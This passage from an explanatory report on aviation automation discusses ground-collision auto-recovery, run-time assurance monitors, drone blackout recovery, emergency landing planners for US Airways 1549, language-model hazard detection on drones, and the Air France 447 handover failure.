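A simple calculation shows how automatic recovery can reduce this problem. If an aircraft is sinking at speed v, and its recovery begins after a delay d and then provides a constant upward acceleration a, the height it loses is

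v × d + v² / (2a).

An aircraft sinking at 50 metres per second, with a one-second delay before it begins accelerating upward at 20 m/s², loses 50 + 50²/(2 × 20), or 112.5 metres, of height before it stops descending. Software that flies the recovery can wait until the aircraft is a little over 112.5 metres above the ground. If a pilot needs another two seconds to notice a warning and respond, the warning must sound at 212.5 metres. A pilot who deliberately pulls out of a dive at 150 metres would set off the warning but not the automatic recovery.

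Sink rates and height losses are much larger at fighter speeds. In the third F-22 case, in 2021, the jet was diving at about 800 mph with its nose 42 degrees down when the software took over at 4,520 feet. If the jet was moving in the direction its nose pointed, it was sinking at about 240 metres per second, and it lost some 850 metres before it levelled off.

Waiting until the last moment to pull up leaves no time for a second attempt if the first fails. Air Combat Command reports that the development tests, which ended in 2010, produced 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. At 95 percent confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 560. The tests cannot establish how often the software would pull up unnecessarily in ordinary service, because that depends on how pilots fly.

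Tucker Hamilton, who directed F-35 testing, told the Air Force Research Laboratory that pilots must not use automatic ground-collision avoidance "as a crutch". A pilot who dived lower because the aircraft had the software would reduce its safety benefit and rely on it to recover with no height to spare.

### Run-time assurance

In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described a general form of this arrangement, which he called Simplex. In Simplex, complicated software controls a system for as long as simple, well-understood software could still return it to safety. One of his examples was the Boeing 777, whose normal flight-control software has a simpler backup derived from the older 747. Engineers now usually call the approach run-time assurance.

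The main controller flies the aircraft and may be too complex to prove safe. A monitor checks the state estimate many times a second, a switch selects which controller's commands reach the control surfaces, and the backup controller performs a limited recovery. The recoverable set is the set of states from which that backup can still bring the aircraft to safety. It is smaller than the set of states that are safe at this instant. For example, an aircraft 50 metres up and sinking at 50 metres per second has not hit anything yet, but the backup in the example above could no longer save it.

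To state the switching rule, let x be the aircraft's present state and R the recoverable set. Let T be the time between two checks plus the time the backup needs to take effect. F(x, T) is every state the aircraft could reach within T while the main controller is still in command. The rule is:

- if F(x, T) ⊆ R, keep the main controller;
- otherwise, switch to the backup.

The symbol ⊆ means that every state in F(x, T) is also in R. If the aircraft passes one check and fails the next, it is still recoverable when the backup starts, because the first check covered the whole period until the backup could take effect. Checking only whether x is in R would not be enough, because the aircraft could leave R during the delay.

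For the sinking aircraft, R contains every state in which its height exceeds v²/(2a). If its sink rate stays constant during the delay, the rule keeps the main controller active only while its height exceeds v × T + v²/(2a), which is the earlier formula with T as the delay. A more conservative monitor would also account for the main controller steepening the dive during the delay.

Engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance and store it, or the software can predict the recovery in flight, as Auto GCAS does. RAYA's learned estimate of how close a drone was to failure served a similar purpose, but RAYA used it to change the main controller's priorities before a switch to a backup controller became necessary.

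Run-time assurance appeals to developers of learned controllers because it can make the safety needed for certification easier to demonstrate. Suppose a learned controller gets into danger once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor and backup fail on one recovery in a million. If the two failures are independent, they cause a catastrophe once in a billion hours. To support the one-in-a-million figure by testing alone, engineers would need about three million successful recoveries. That is far more than the 1,670 flown with Auto GCAS, but much easier to simulate than the three billion hours of general flying needed to test the overall rate directly. Engineers can also analyse a short, fixed manoeuvre mathematically, which they cannot easily do for a large neural network.

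In 2017, ASTM International published F3269, a standard for this kind of design in uncrewed aircraft. A 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general and added "run-time assurance" to the title. The standard gives developers a common way to describe and justify the monitor and backup, but following it is not enough to get an aircraft certified.

The Air Force has tested a related idea on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that software can fly. In April 2026, its test pilot school put a third-party autonomous agent on the aircraft and tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits, according to *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, an Air Force release carried by EIN Presswire. The release gives no results for the rules, so it doesn't show that they prevented any accident.

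### When damage shrinks the recoverable set

The monitor's calculation includes the aircraft's upward acceleration, which damage can reduce. If damage halves it to 10 m/s², the aircraft in the example loses 50 + 50²/(2 × 10), or 175 metres. A monitor that still uses the undamaged figure would not trigger the backup until about 112.5 metres above the ground. The backup would then work as designed, but the aircraft would hit the ground at a descent rate of about 35 metres per second.

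Engineers could make the monitor always assume the lower acceleration. It would then act at 175 metres, 1.25 seconds sooner at this sink rate. On a healthy aircraft, acting sooner would cause some of the unnecessary interventions that waiting avoids.

A better solution is to measure what the aircraft can still do and update the calculation. The captain of Qantas 32 did this by hand, testing the controls at a safe height. Software could compare the acceleration it commands with the acceleration that results, but gentle flying reveals little about how the aircraft would handle a maximum pull-up, because a wing that responds normally at 1.5 g may be unable to produce 3 g, or may break.

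### Drones that lose their cameras

The backup also needs to aim for a state that is actually safe. In *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages*, Zhang and Jiao (2026) simulated a case in which hovering, a seemingly obvious choice for a quadrotor drone, was the wrong one.

The drones flew around a circle one metre in radius for 32 seconds, at about 19 centimetres per second, using two cameras and motion sensors to estimate their position. Each flight included one of two kinds of camera blackout. One kind lasted eight seconds, wherever the drone was. The other covered a 1.35-metre stretch of the route and ended only when the drone left it. The two kinds look identical when they begin, but hovering is a good response only to the first, because a drone that hovers within the blacked-out stretch doesn't regain its camera images.

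Zhang and Jiao added a recovery layer that moves the drone to test whether a loss of images is tied to its location. The layer alters the path the drone follows, without replacing the controller or changing its settings. When no usable image has arrived for 0.15 seconds, the layer brakes the drone and backs it up about half a metre along the path it has just flown. If the images return on the way back, the location probably caused the blackout, so the layer sends the drone forward again and does not stop it at the next loss. If they do not return, the drone hovers for up to six seconds and then continues along the route.

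Reversing works only if the drone has not flown too far into the dark stretch. It typically travels about 8 centimetres before it starts braking and another 12 before it stops, well within the half-metre allowance. As with the fighter's loss of height, the total is the distance covered during a delay plus the distance covered while slowing down. At 1.75 times the speed, the worst-case stopping distance would use up the whole allowance, and the drone might still be in the dark after reversing.

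The main experiment covered 48 simulated scenes and 1,920 flights, and the researchers chose the comparisons in advance. They later added the hovering and SimpleFlight runs on the same scenes. A flight counted as complete if the drone finished close to its route and its position estimate was within 15 centimetres of its true position. Hard failures included straying more than two metres from the commanded position and breaking limits on height, tilt or speed.

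| Controller | Timed blackouts completed | Dark stretches completed | Hard failures in 192 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI, a predictive controller | 70 of 96 | 69 of 96 | 13 |
| MPPI, hovering until images return | 93 of 96 | 0 of 96 | 15 |
| MPPI with recovery layer | 92 of 96 | 70 of 96 | 7 |
| MPPI with recovery layer and map | 93 of 96 | 85 of 96 | 1 |
| SimpleFlight, a learned controller | 66 of 96 | 78 of 96 | 16 |
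| SimpleFlight with recovery layer | 94 of 96 | 83 of 96 | 4 |
| DATT-L1, a learned controller that adapts | 57 of 96 | 67 of 96 | 5 |
| DATT-L1 with recovery layer | 78 of 96 | 67 of 96 | 0 |

The layer helped all three controllers with timed blackouts but made little difference to the number of dark stretches they completed, and the improvement for SimpleFlight was small enough to be chance. MPPI completed more of them only when the researchers added a second program, which corrected the drone's position by matching new images to a map made before the blackout.

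The reason is what comes into view when the images return. Without images, the position error grew to about 8 centimetres after four seconds and 25 to 30 centimetres after seven, at much the same rate whether the drone stopped or kept going. If the drone had stopped or backed up, the returning images showed familiar surroundings, and its software removed 92 to 98 percent of the error. If it had crossed the dark stretch, the surroundings were unfamiliar and much of the error often remained. The map generally reduced position errors larger than about 3.3 centimetres but made smaller ones worse.

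Each system's score is the worse of its two results. In the planned main comparison, MPPI with both additions scored 88.5 percent, 29 points more than DATT-L1, but DATT-L1 turned out to be one of the weaker alternatives. MPPI alone scored 71.9 percent, so the additions raised its score by about 17 points. They also delayed the drones by 9 to 14 seconds on a 32-second flight.

The layer did not intervene in healthy flights in the tests. A short list of scripted rules was enough for this narrow problem. The scripted layer completed 95 of 96 validation flights, while learned versions completed 93 or 94.

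The comparison omits an obvious alternative, a drone that hovers for a fixed time and then continues. It might have handled both kinds of blackout without backing up, though it would have gone longer without images before crossing the dark stretch. All the controlled flights were simulated, with the drone flying slowly around a circular route without obstacles.

### False data and missing safe states

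Like NASA's software for steering by engine thrust, the recovery layer and Auto GCAS respond to an effect whatever its cause, which is their main strength in handling N+1 problems. The recovery layer works the same way whatever made the images disappear, and Auto GCAS works the same way whether a pilot has fainted or is looking at a display.

That advantage disappears when the cause also corrupts the state estimate. In the altitude example, suppose the stored terrain is 30 metres too low. The monitor acts only when the estimated height falls to 112.5 metres, but the true height is then 82.5 metres, which is too low to recover. A 30-metre buffer would fix this, but the monitor would then act 0.6 seconds sooner. No reasonable buffer would cover an error as large as the one on the Amazon drones, whose software registered them as on the ground when they were about 200 feet up.

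False data can also make a backup act when it should not. The envelope protection on Qantas 72 was in effect a backup controller for the pilots, and it pushed the nose down to recover from a stall that was not happening. Giving the monitor its own sensors would make such errors less likely, but would not help if both sets of sensors lost power, as may have happened in the first Korean crash.

Even with perfect data, a backup controller can reach a safe state only if one exists. Hovering kept the drones in the dark stretch without images, and 13 of the 96 flights ended in hard failures. Auto GCAS leaves a fighter upright and clear of the ground, which is safe if the pilot soon recovers. Otherwise, someone or something else must land the aircraft, a larger task that Autoland is designed to handle.

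Pulling up also depends on having enough speed or thrust. An aircraft that has lost power in all its engines can climb for a few seconds by giving up speed, but then it has to descend. No backup controller can prevent this, so the aircraft's safety depends on where it comes down.

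## US Airways 1549 and software that chooses where to land

On January 15, 2009, US Airways flight 1549 lost almost all thrust in both engines, and its crew had about three and a half minutes to choose among two airports and a river. Investigators later simulated landings at the airports, and Atkins gave the same problem to planning software that her group had written before the accident. Both tests showed that the aircraft could have reached a runway only if it had turned back almost immediately.

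### Two airports and a river

The Airbus A320 had left New York's LaGuardia Airport with 155 people aboard and was climbing through about 2,800 feet when it hit a flock of Canada geese. According to the NTSB's accident report, an eight-pound bird went into the core of each engine. The certification test for an engine core uses a 2.5-pound bird. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. LaGuardia was about 4.5 miles behind the aircraft, and Teterboro Airport in New Jersey was about 9.5 miles away.

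| Seconds after the bird strike | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | Captain Chesley Sullenberger took over the controls |
| 17 | He called for the checklist for two failed engines |
| 22 | He radioed that he was turning back to LaGuardia |
| 54 | The controller offered runway 13 at LaGuardia |
| 59 | Sullenberger declined and said they might end up in the Hudson River |
| 99 | He asked about Teterboro |
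| 134 | He told the controller they could not reach it |
| About 210 | The aircraft touched down on the river |

Airbus had written the checklist for engine failures above 20,000 feet, where airliners spend most of their time. It was three pages long, and its restart procedure called for 300 knots, but the aircraft never exceeded 214 after the strike. Nothing in the cockpit showed that the engines were too damaged to restart, so the first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart them. The crew completed about a third of the checklist and never reached the part on ditching.

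Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that generates electricity, immediately instead of waiting for its place in the checklist. This kept the A320's full envelope protection working. The NTSB noted that a crew following the checklist in order would not have reached that step in time. Automation scripted to follow the same checklist would have had the same problem.

Sullenberger was less successful at holding his speed. He believed he was flying at the best gliding speed, but the aircraft was slower than that for most of the descent. Over the last 200 feet it was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that gives a proper margin above a stall. This contributed to a hard touchdown that damaged the fuselage. Everyone survived, but five people were seriously injured. Software would probably have held the speed better, but no software on the aircraft could have suggested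 landing in the river.

### Turning back in the simulator

In April 2009, the investigators programmed an A320 simulator in France with the flight's weight, wind and path. In 15 usable runs, pilots who knew exactly what was about to happen turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed. They landed on runway 13 at LaGuardia in 5 of 7 attempts, on runway 22 in 2 of 6, and at Teterboro in 1 of 2, an overall success rate of 53 percent.

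The investigators tried a more realistic return only once. They allowed 35 seconds to recognise the failure and decide what to do, and the aircraft did not reach runway 13. A rough calculation supports this result, which is weak evidence on its own because it comes from a single run. According to the checklist, a gliding A320 descends at about 1,600 feet per minute and covers up to 2.5 miles for each 1,000 feet of height. An aircraft gliding the wrong way for 35 seconds would therefore lose about 930 feet, or 2.3 miles of range, and also end up farther from the runway.

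Landing on the river was difficult too. Airbus had certified the A320 for ditching assuming it would meet the water at a descent angle of about half a degree. In 11 of 12 simulator runs, pilots aiming for that angle came down at 1.5 to 3.6 degrees, and Flight 1549 itself came down at 3.4 degrees.

The NTSB concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival. Airbus agreed, although it told the board that a return to runway 13 had been technically feasible, according to ABC7 New York. CBS News reported that an immediate return would "barely" have worked, and that Sullenberger had no way of knowing it would.

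### A planner that finds runways within gliding range

Software could have given him that information. In *Emergency Landing Automation Aids*, Atkins (2010) applied an emergency planner that her group had coded in 2004 and 2005, changing only the data on how the aircraft glides.

The planner starts with the aircraft's position, height, heading and speed, the wind, and a database of US airports. It projects the best glide in several directions to estimate the area the aircraft can reach. It discards any runway that is outside that area, too short or too narrow, and scores the rest:

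score = 0.15 × (length + width + approach aids + margin) + 0.10 × (headwind + low crosswind + surface + facilities).

Each quantity is scaled from 0 to 1. The margin is how far the runway lies inside the edge of the reachable area, and the facilities are for repairing the aircraft.

The planner then calculates the shortest path to the highest-scoring runway, typically a turn, a straight stretch and another turn. If the aircraft would run out of height on that path, the planner tries the next runway. If it would arrive too high, the planner lengthens the final approach or adds an S-turn. The whole calculation took less than a second on an ordinary PC.

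Atkins ran the planner from positions four seconds apart in the flight recorder data. She measured time from the moment the aircraft reached its highest point, a few seconds after the bird strike.

| Seconds after greatest height | Height | Runway the planner selected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,026 ft | LaGuardia 31 |
| 8 | 2,949 ft | LaGuardia 13 |
| 12 | 2,789 ft | LaGuardia 22, with little margin |
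| 16 | Lower still | None |

Atkins's 2011 article put the limits at about 10 seconds for runway 31 and 20 seconds for the others. She counted from the loss of thrust, which may explain the difference. By either count, there was very little time to turn back. Startle alone can impair a pilot's thinking for 30 seconds, and Sullenberger's first message about turning back came 22 seconds after the strike.

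The planner scored runway 31 at 0.99 and runway 13 at 0.90, mainly because runway 31 had a headwind, which shortens the landing. But runway 31 was also the first to go out of reach. Atkins intended pilots to approve each plan before it was flown. A pilot who took five seconds to do so could have turned towards runway 31 when it was no longer reachable, while runway 13 was still within easy range. The planner could avoid this by starting each plan from where the aircraft will be once the pilot has had time to respond. Run-time assurance monitors allow for delay in a similar way.

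### What hindsight supplied

Atkins's input to the planner specified that both engines had failed permanently, which the crew did not know. The left engine was still turning, and more than a minute after the strike Sullenberger thought it was recovering a little. Atkins suggested that software could detect such a failure by comparing the throttle setting with the thrust produced. But engineers would have to decide how much thrust must be lost, and for how long, to justify turning an airliner around. The NTSB found that engine computers could detect a problem but not identify the damage. Three US research projects on identifying engine damage, begun between 1998 and 2007, had ended for lack of money.

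The planner also used the average wind over the recorded flight, including minutes after the point at which each plan began. This probably made little difference, because the wind was fairly steady and an airliner calculates the current wind as it flies.

Atkins's assumed gliding speed of 160 knots is more questionable. The NTSB gives the A320's best gliding speed that day as about 223 knots with the flaps retracted, and the lowest speed with a proper stall margin as about 204. Extending the flaps would have made 160 knots safer, but the added drag would have kept the aircraft from gliding as far as the planner assumed.

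Speed has a large effect on a turn. The radius is

r = V² / (g × tan φ),

where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At the planner's bank of 35 degrees, a half-turn covers about 1.7 nautical miles at 160 knots and 3.3 at 223. Even at the planner's own glide ratio, the longer turn costs an extra 630 feet or so, about a fifth of the available height.

Other assumptions were cautious. Atkins gave the aircraft no thrust and ignored the height, up to 640 feet, that it could gain by slowing from 200 knots to 160. That height would cancel the error in the calculation, but a crew could not safely have flown so slowly with the flaps retracted. The planner also listed only LaGuardia's runways, although one simulator pilot had landed at Teterboro. Some of the planner's errors lengthen the limit of 16 or 20 seconds and others shorten it, so the limit is only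 approximate.

The planner's map did not include buildings, hills or other aircraft. Flights were still taking off from LaGuardia, and the controller did not ask the tower to stop departures until 38 seconds after the bird strike. Atkins proposed sending the emergency plan to controllers automatically so that they could clear the runway sooner.

The map also lacked the river, so once every runway was out of reach, the planner could only report that the aircraft needed to land somewhere else, with about three minutes of flight remaining. That report would still have been useful, because the controller kept suggesting runways without realising that the aircraft was too low to reach them, and the crew spent about 35 seconds considering Teterboro.

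### From detecting a fault to reaching the ground

A full emergency system would have to detect the fault, estimate how the aircraft can still fly, find the places it can reach, weigh the danger at each one and fly there. Atkins's test of flight 1549 mainly covered the search for a runway and a path.

Estimating performance is much harder after structural damage than after a loss of thrust, because the aircraft no longer handles as its designers calculated. For an F-16 with a jammed aileron, Atkins describes software that starts with a fast turn the fighter can sustain, then guides it through other stable conditions until the software finds a slow, straight descent suitable for landing. This takes time and height, which flight 1549 did not have.

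The steps also depend on each other. Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts of Queensland University of Technology, writing in Aerospace Testing International in 2026, point out that the nearest landing site is not always the safest. A faulty aircraft may also be unable to reach the safest site. They argue that engineers should therefore design the steps as a single system.

Weighing the danger requires an estimate of what happens if the aircraft falls short. If p is the chance of reaching a site, the expected number of deaths from trying is

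p × (deaths if it arrives) + (1 − p) × (deaths if it does not).

Suppose, for illustration, that ditching flight 1549 would kill an average of 31 of the 155 people aboard, that a failed return to LaGuardia would kill everyone aboard and 50 people on the ground, and that a successful return would kill nobody. Turning back would then be the better choice only if its chance of success were above 85 percent. The simulator pilots, who turned back immediately, succeeded in 53 percent of attempts.

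The NTSB noted that a direct return would have crossed Manhattan, but Atkins's score has no term for people on the ground. It gives repair facilities the same weight as crosswind. Engineers can change the weights, but someone has to decide what they should be before the flight.

Michael Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, suggested a fixed order of priorities to the magazine Flying: human life, then animal life, then property. In his example, a failing aircraft can come down in a car park beside a school, in a field of animals or on an empty road, and under these priorities it would land on the road. The priorities are not enough to decide a case like flight 1549, in which every option endangered people and the choice depended on probabilities.

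Luuk van Dijk, who founded the flight-software company Daedalean, told Flying that a machine can have a plan ready before anything goes wrong. A planner as fast as Atkins's could recalculate every second during a climb, so a route back to LaGuardia would have been ready when the geese struck. The delay would then come from detecting the failure and getting the pilot's approval. Skipping that approval would save several seconds, but a false reading of lost thrust could make the software turn around an airliner with working engines at low altitude.

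### When a drone should not go home

Most drones have a much simpler, scripted plan for a common fault, the loss of the radio link to their operator. Typically, the drone waits a few seconds for the signal to return, climbs to a preset height, flies straight back to the launch point and lands. Other drones are programmed to hover or land where they are. Operators and air traffic controllers can know in advance what the drone will do, which is an advantage when nobody can send it commands.

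The script works badly when its assumptions about the flight are wrong. For example, a drone that flies at 15 metres per second and has 20 minutes of battery covers 6 kilometres in its first four minutes with a tailwind of 10 metres per second. If it then loses its link and turns for home, it flies against the wind at only 5 metres per second. It covers 4.8 kilometres in its remaining 16 minutes and comes down 1.2 kilometres short. In that wind, the drone could return safely only if it turned back within the first three minutes and 20 seconds. A script that checked whether the battery was sufficient to fly home against the wind could choose a nearer landing place, if somebody had supplied one.

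Going home is also wrong if a crane is on the direct route, if another aircraft is blocking the landing pad, or if the interference that cut the link has also disrupted GPS. Landing at once avoids the journey but is dangerous over a crowd, a motorway or water. In 2010, a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link and flew close to the restricted airspace around Washington, DC. Atkins cites the incident as an example of lost link, which was then among the most common faults on uncrewed aircraft. She argues that these aircraft should depend less on the link, so that they can first move away from people and then decide whether to continue or land.

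### Asking a language model during flight

Engineers can add rules for wind, cranes and blocked landing pads, but they cannot list every strange thing a drone might encounter. Some researchers have therefore tried large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text and may identify a hazard that no engineer wrote down. But the drone keeps moving while the model produces its answer.

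*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built at Stanford University to deal with this delay. Software first turns the camera's view into a short description, such as "a drone on the red box". A small model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. A fast detector compares this embedding with those from earlier, uneventful flights. If none is similar enough, it flags an anomaly and sends the description to a larger language model, which either lets the flight continue or picks a fallback, such as landing in a field.

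Meanwhile, the drone's planner keeps the fallbacks available. It calculates a path to each fallback and keeps all the paths identical for as long as the model may take to answer. Suppose the model needs 1.5 seconds, but the drone, at its current speed, must turn within one second to reach a car park. The planner then has to either slow the drone, which is what usually happens in practice, or drop the car park from the fallbacks.

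The team tested this in 500 simulated scenarios, and the drone reached the model's chosen landing area every time. An earlier planner that kept fallbacks but ignored the delay succeeded in 23 percent, and one that looked for a path only after the danger was confirmed succeeded in 15 percent. This is strong evidence for the planner, at least when the drone flies as expected. The tests did not measure the model's judgement, because a run counted as a success even if the model had chosen the wrong place.

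The team tested judgement separately by having the model classify whether written descriptions of unusual scenes an air taxi might encounter required a fallback. The delays in the table come from timing tests on the drone's computer, which queried the models over the internet.

| Model, reasoning step by step | Hazards correctly acted on | Harmless oddities treated as hazards | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
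| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 28% | 3.1 s |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 10% | 18.9 s |

The simulation had allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, so both models would have missed that deadline. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 but took six times as long. On flight 1549, an answer after 19 seconds would have arrived at about the time the last runway went out of reach. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may well be faster and more accurate. The planner would still need a reliable upper limit on the delay, and the team left open what the drone should do if the answer comes late.

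False alarms could also be frequent. The team set the detector to flag about 5 percent of normal scenes. If one scene in 1,000 is dangerous and the detector catches all of those, then with GPT-4's error rates the drone would make five or six needless diversions for each necessary one. That may be acceptable for a delivery drone with a safe field nearby, but less so for an air taxi.

Unfamiliar scenery can increase false alarms. In a driving simulator, a detector that worked directly from images wrongly flagged 5 percent of normal scenes. When the researchers removed its records of the routes used in the test, it wrongly flagged 57 percent, because it reacted to new surroundings as well as to new dangers.

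Sinha and colleagues also flew a real quadrotor that was meant to land on a red box. When another drone occupied the red box, the quadrotor diverted to a blue one, and when both boxes were occupied, it went to a holding area. A keyboard on the floor set off the detector, but the model correctly let the landing continue. These demonstrations covered too few situations to establish a success rate.

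### Finding landing places before they are needed

In Sinha's system, people had marked every landing area in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that removes the need for this. FORTRESS starts with a description of a suitable landing place, such as "empty flat roofs". During normal flight, a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, marks matching points in the camera's view. The software converts these into map positions and stores them, so if an emergency begins, the drone already has a list of places and does not have to wait several seconds for the model.

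The model sometimes marked unsafe points as landing sites, including ones near people or cars, and roofs so cramped that landing would take difficult manoeuvres. FORTRESS therefore checks the surroundings separately. Before the emergency, a language model lists general dangers, such as being near people or high temperatures. In flight, the software compares the embedding of each nearby scene with those dangers. It treats a scene as unsafe if it is closer to one of the dangers than nearly all known safe scenes are. A planner then looks for a path whose most dangerous point is as safe as possible.

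This comparison can distinguish a ladder from a person standing on a ladder, even if people and ladders appear only separately in the safe records. Its accuracy depended heavily on which model produced the embeddings. The table shows the average of its accuracy on dangerous scenes and its accuracy on safe ones.

| Method | Boat, invented scenes | Vehicle, invented scenes | Walking robot, real scenes |
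|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 72% | 78% | 90% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 81% | 90% | 66% |
| Asking o3-mini, a reasoning model, directly | 83% | 83% | 87% |

With any single choice of embeddings, FORTRESS lost to o3-mini in at least one of the three settings. It beat o3-mini in all three only when the best embeddings were chosen for each setting after seeing the results. Its clearer advantage is speed, since comparing embeddings is much quicker than waiting for a reasoning model.

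None of these three settings involved an aircraft. Ganai and colleagues also report that FORTRESS made flights safer and found usable paths more often, both in simulation and on a real quadrotor.

### Improvising or choosing from a menu

All of these systems choose from options that people supplied, but the options differ in how specific they are.

| System | What people supplied | What the software worked out |
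|---|---|---|
| Lost-link script | The response itself | When to start it |
| Atkins's planner | A list of runways and the scoring weights | Which runways were in reach, and a path |
| Sinha and colleagues | A few marked landing areas | Whether to divert, and to which area |
| Ganai and colleagues | Descriptions of suitable places | Actual places, their dangers and a path |

Garmin's Autoland resembles Atkins's planner in this respect, since it chooses among airports in a database.

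The Hudson was not on Atkins's list. The Stanford system of 2024 could have chosen it only if somebody had marked a stretch of the river as a landing area. FORTRESS might have found it if its descriptions had included open water. Sullenberger told investigators that the river was the only place long, wide and smooth enough. He started from what a landing requires and looked for any place that provided it.

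Ditching, however, was already an established procedure. The A320 was certified for it, and the checklist had a section on it that the crew never reached. The captain chose a known type of landing and found an unlisted place to do it, which is close to what FORTRESS attempts. The crew of United 232 went further and found a new way to steer. The planners in the two Stanford systems could not have done that, because they rely on a fixed model of how the drone responds to its controls.

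Developers may deliberately limit the software's landing options for safety. Engineers can inspect a list of landing areas before a flight, whereas a model with more freedom can suggest a roof with people on it. Jonathan Lovegren of Wisk, which is developing a self-flying air taxi, told Flying magazine that the company's software will follow fixed rules and that engineers will work out its responses in advance.

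Researchers could test for improvisation by removing every suitable option from the list and checking whether the system finds another. In the Stanford quadrotor flights, a suitable fallback was always available. Even when other drones occupied both boxes, the quadrotor still had the holding area that the researchers had provided.

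## Air France 447 and remote pilots: giving a person control during an emergency

When flight software has no suitable option left, it can still give control to a person. Most autopilots do this by disconnecting. On June 1, 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic with two qualified pilots at the controls. The Airbus A330's engines, wings and control surfaces were working, but about a minute later the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people aboard.

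### From blocked probes to a stall

An airliner measures its airspeed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes in which the oncoming air builds up pressure. If ice blocks the opening, the pressure no longer matches the speed. On Air France 447, the A330's three probes gave false readings at the same time. BEA's *Final Report* (2012), a presentation of the French investigation, begins its sequence of events with ice crystals blocking the probes. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes wording that describes this only as the "likely" cause of the false speeds.

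According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, Airbus and Air France already knew the probes had deficiencies and had started modifying aircraft two days before the crash. EASA had studied earlier icing events and decided not to make the change mandatory.

On Air France 447, the flight computers stopped relying on the data, whereas those on Qantas 72, also an A330, had acted on false data. Within seconds of each other, the autopilot and autothrust disconnected and the flight controls changed from normal law to alternate law, a mode without the usual protection against stalling. This left the pilots flying manually at an altitude close to the upper limit of the aircraft's flight envelope.

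The captain had left for a rest about ten minutes earlier. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, had 2,936 flight hours, and his colleague had 6,547. The BEA accident report gives these timings:

| Seconds after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The pilot flying took the controls and pulled the nose up |
| 11 | His colleague said they had lost the speeds |
| 31 | The left-hand display showed a correct speed again, 223 knots |
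| 45 | His colleague began calling the captain |
| 46 | A continuous stall warning began; the pilot flying set full thrust and kept pulling |
| About 60 | All the displayed speeds agreed, at 185 knots |
| 97 | The captain returned, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| About 130 | The pilot flying lowered the nose, and the stall warning, which had stopped, started again |
| 263 | The recording ended |

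The climb used up the aircraft's speed. If thrust only balances drag, an aircraft that starts at speed v and climbs a height h slows to

√(v² − 2gh).

At Mach 0.8, the A330 was moving at roughly 240 metres per second. Climbing from 35,000 to 38,000 feet would reduce that to about 200. The air was also thinner at the top of the climb. At the same angle of attack, a wing produces about 45 percent as much lift at a displayed speed of 185 knots as at 275. The angle had to increase sharply to hold the aircraft up, and it soon passed the point at which the wing stalled.

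The left-hand airspeed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. If the pilots had kept the wings level and the nose about where it was, and added a little thrust, the aircraft would probably have stayed near its cruising altitude until the correct airspeed readings returned.

### Why two pilots in their seats did not recover

Air France had a procedure for losing the airspeed readings, and all three pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season, so the failure was not an N+1 problem. BEA found that the crew never connected the failure with the procedure. The pilots had no time to prepare to take control, and Sarter and colleagues suggest that startle may explain the flying pilot's abrupt first movements of the stick.

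The crew then faced confusing cues. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds, and BEA thought the crew might never have identified the stall warning through the noise. The pilot flying may also have believed that the aircraft was going too fast, when it was too slow. The rushing air was loud, and he may have mistaken the stall's shaking for the vibration he associated with excessive speed. At one point he reduced thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

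The flight director probably encouraged him to pull up. This display uses a pair of crossbars to show a pilot where to point the nose. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings failed, then reappeared four seconds before the continuous stall warning, directing a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The unreliable-airspeed procedure recommends switching them off for this reason, but the crew had left them on.

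The stall warning later became misleading. It stopped after 54 seconds because the aircraft was falling so steeply that the computers rejected the speed readings. When the pilot eventually lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning resumed. The captain, who had missed the beginning, came back to an alarm that kept starting and stopping, and he did not identify the stall either.

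The accident shows how a sudden handover can fail, but it doesn't establish how often that happens or that such handovers usually end in a crash. BEA also studied earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings, and those crews survived and later described their own doubts about the stall warning.

Practice may explain some of the differences between pilots. In a small study reported in *Managing the Unexpected* (Werfelman, 2023), airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed. Test pilots deal with unusual aircraft behaviour as part of their work, while an airline pilot may hear few stall warnings in a career.

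### Rushby's proposal that automation should never give up

In the slides *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, computer scientist John Rushby criticises current automation for disengaging when conditions become difficult and leaving the pilot to deal with the result. He contrasts this with human crews, who hand over control explicitly. One pilot says "your airplane", the other says "my airplane", and somebody is flying throughout.

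Rushby proposes that software should at least follow the same procedure. It would then have to keep flying until a person accepts control, even in conditions that now cause it to disconnect, such as contradictory sensor readings or a situation its designers did not foresee. He calls this principle "never give up".

He argues that there was no truly safe way to fly Air France 447 without airspeed readings, and that the best available option was to hold a suitable pitch angle and thrust setting. Pilots learn to do this, and he thinks automation could do it at least as well. The instruments this requires were still working, because ice in a pitot probe does not affect the sensors that measure the nose angle or the engines.

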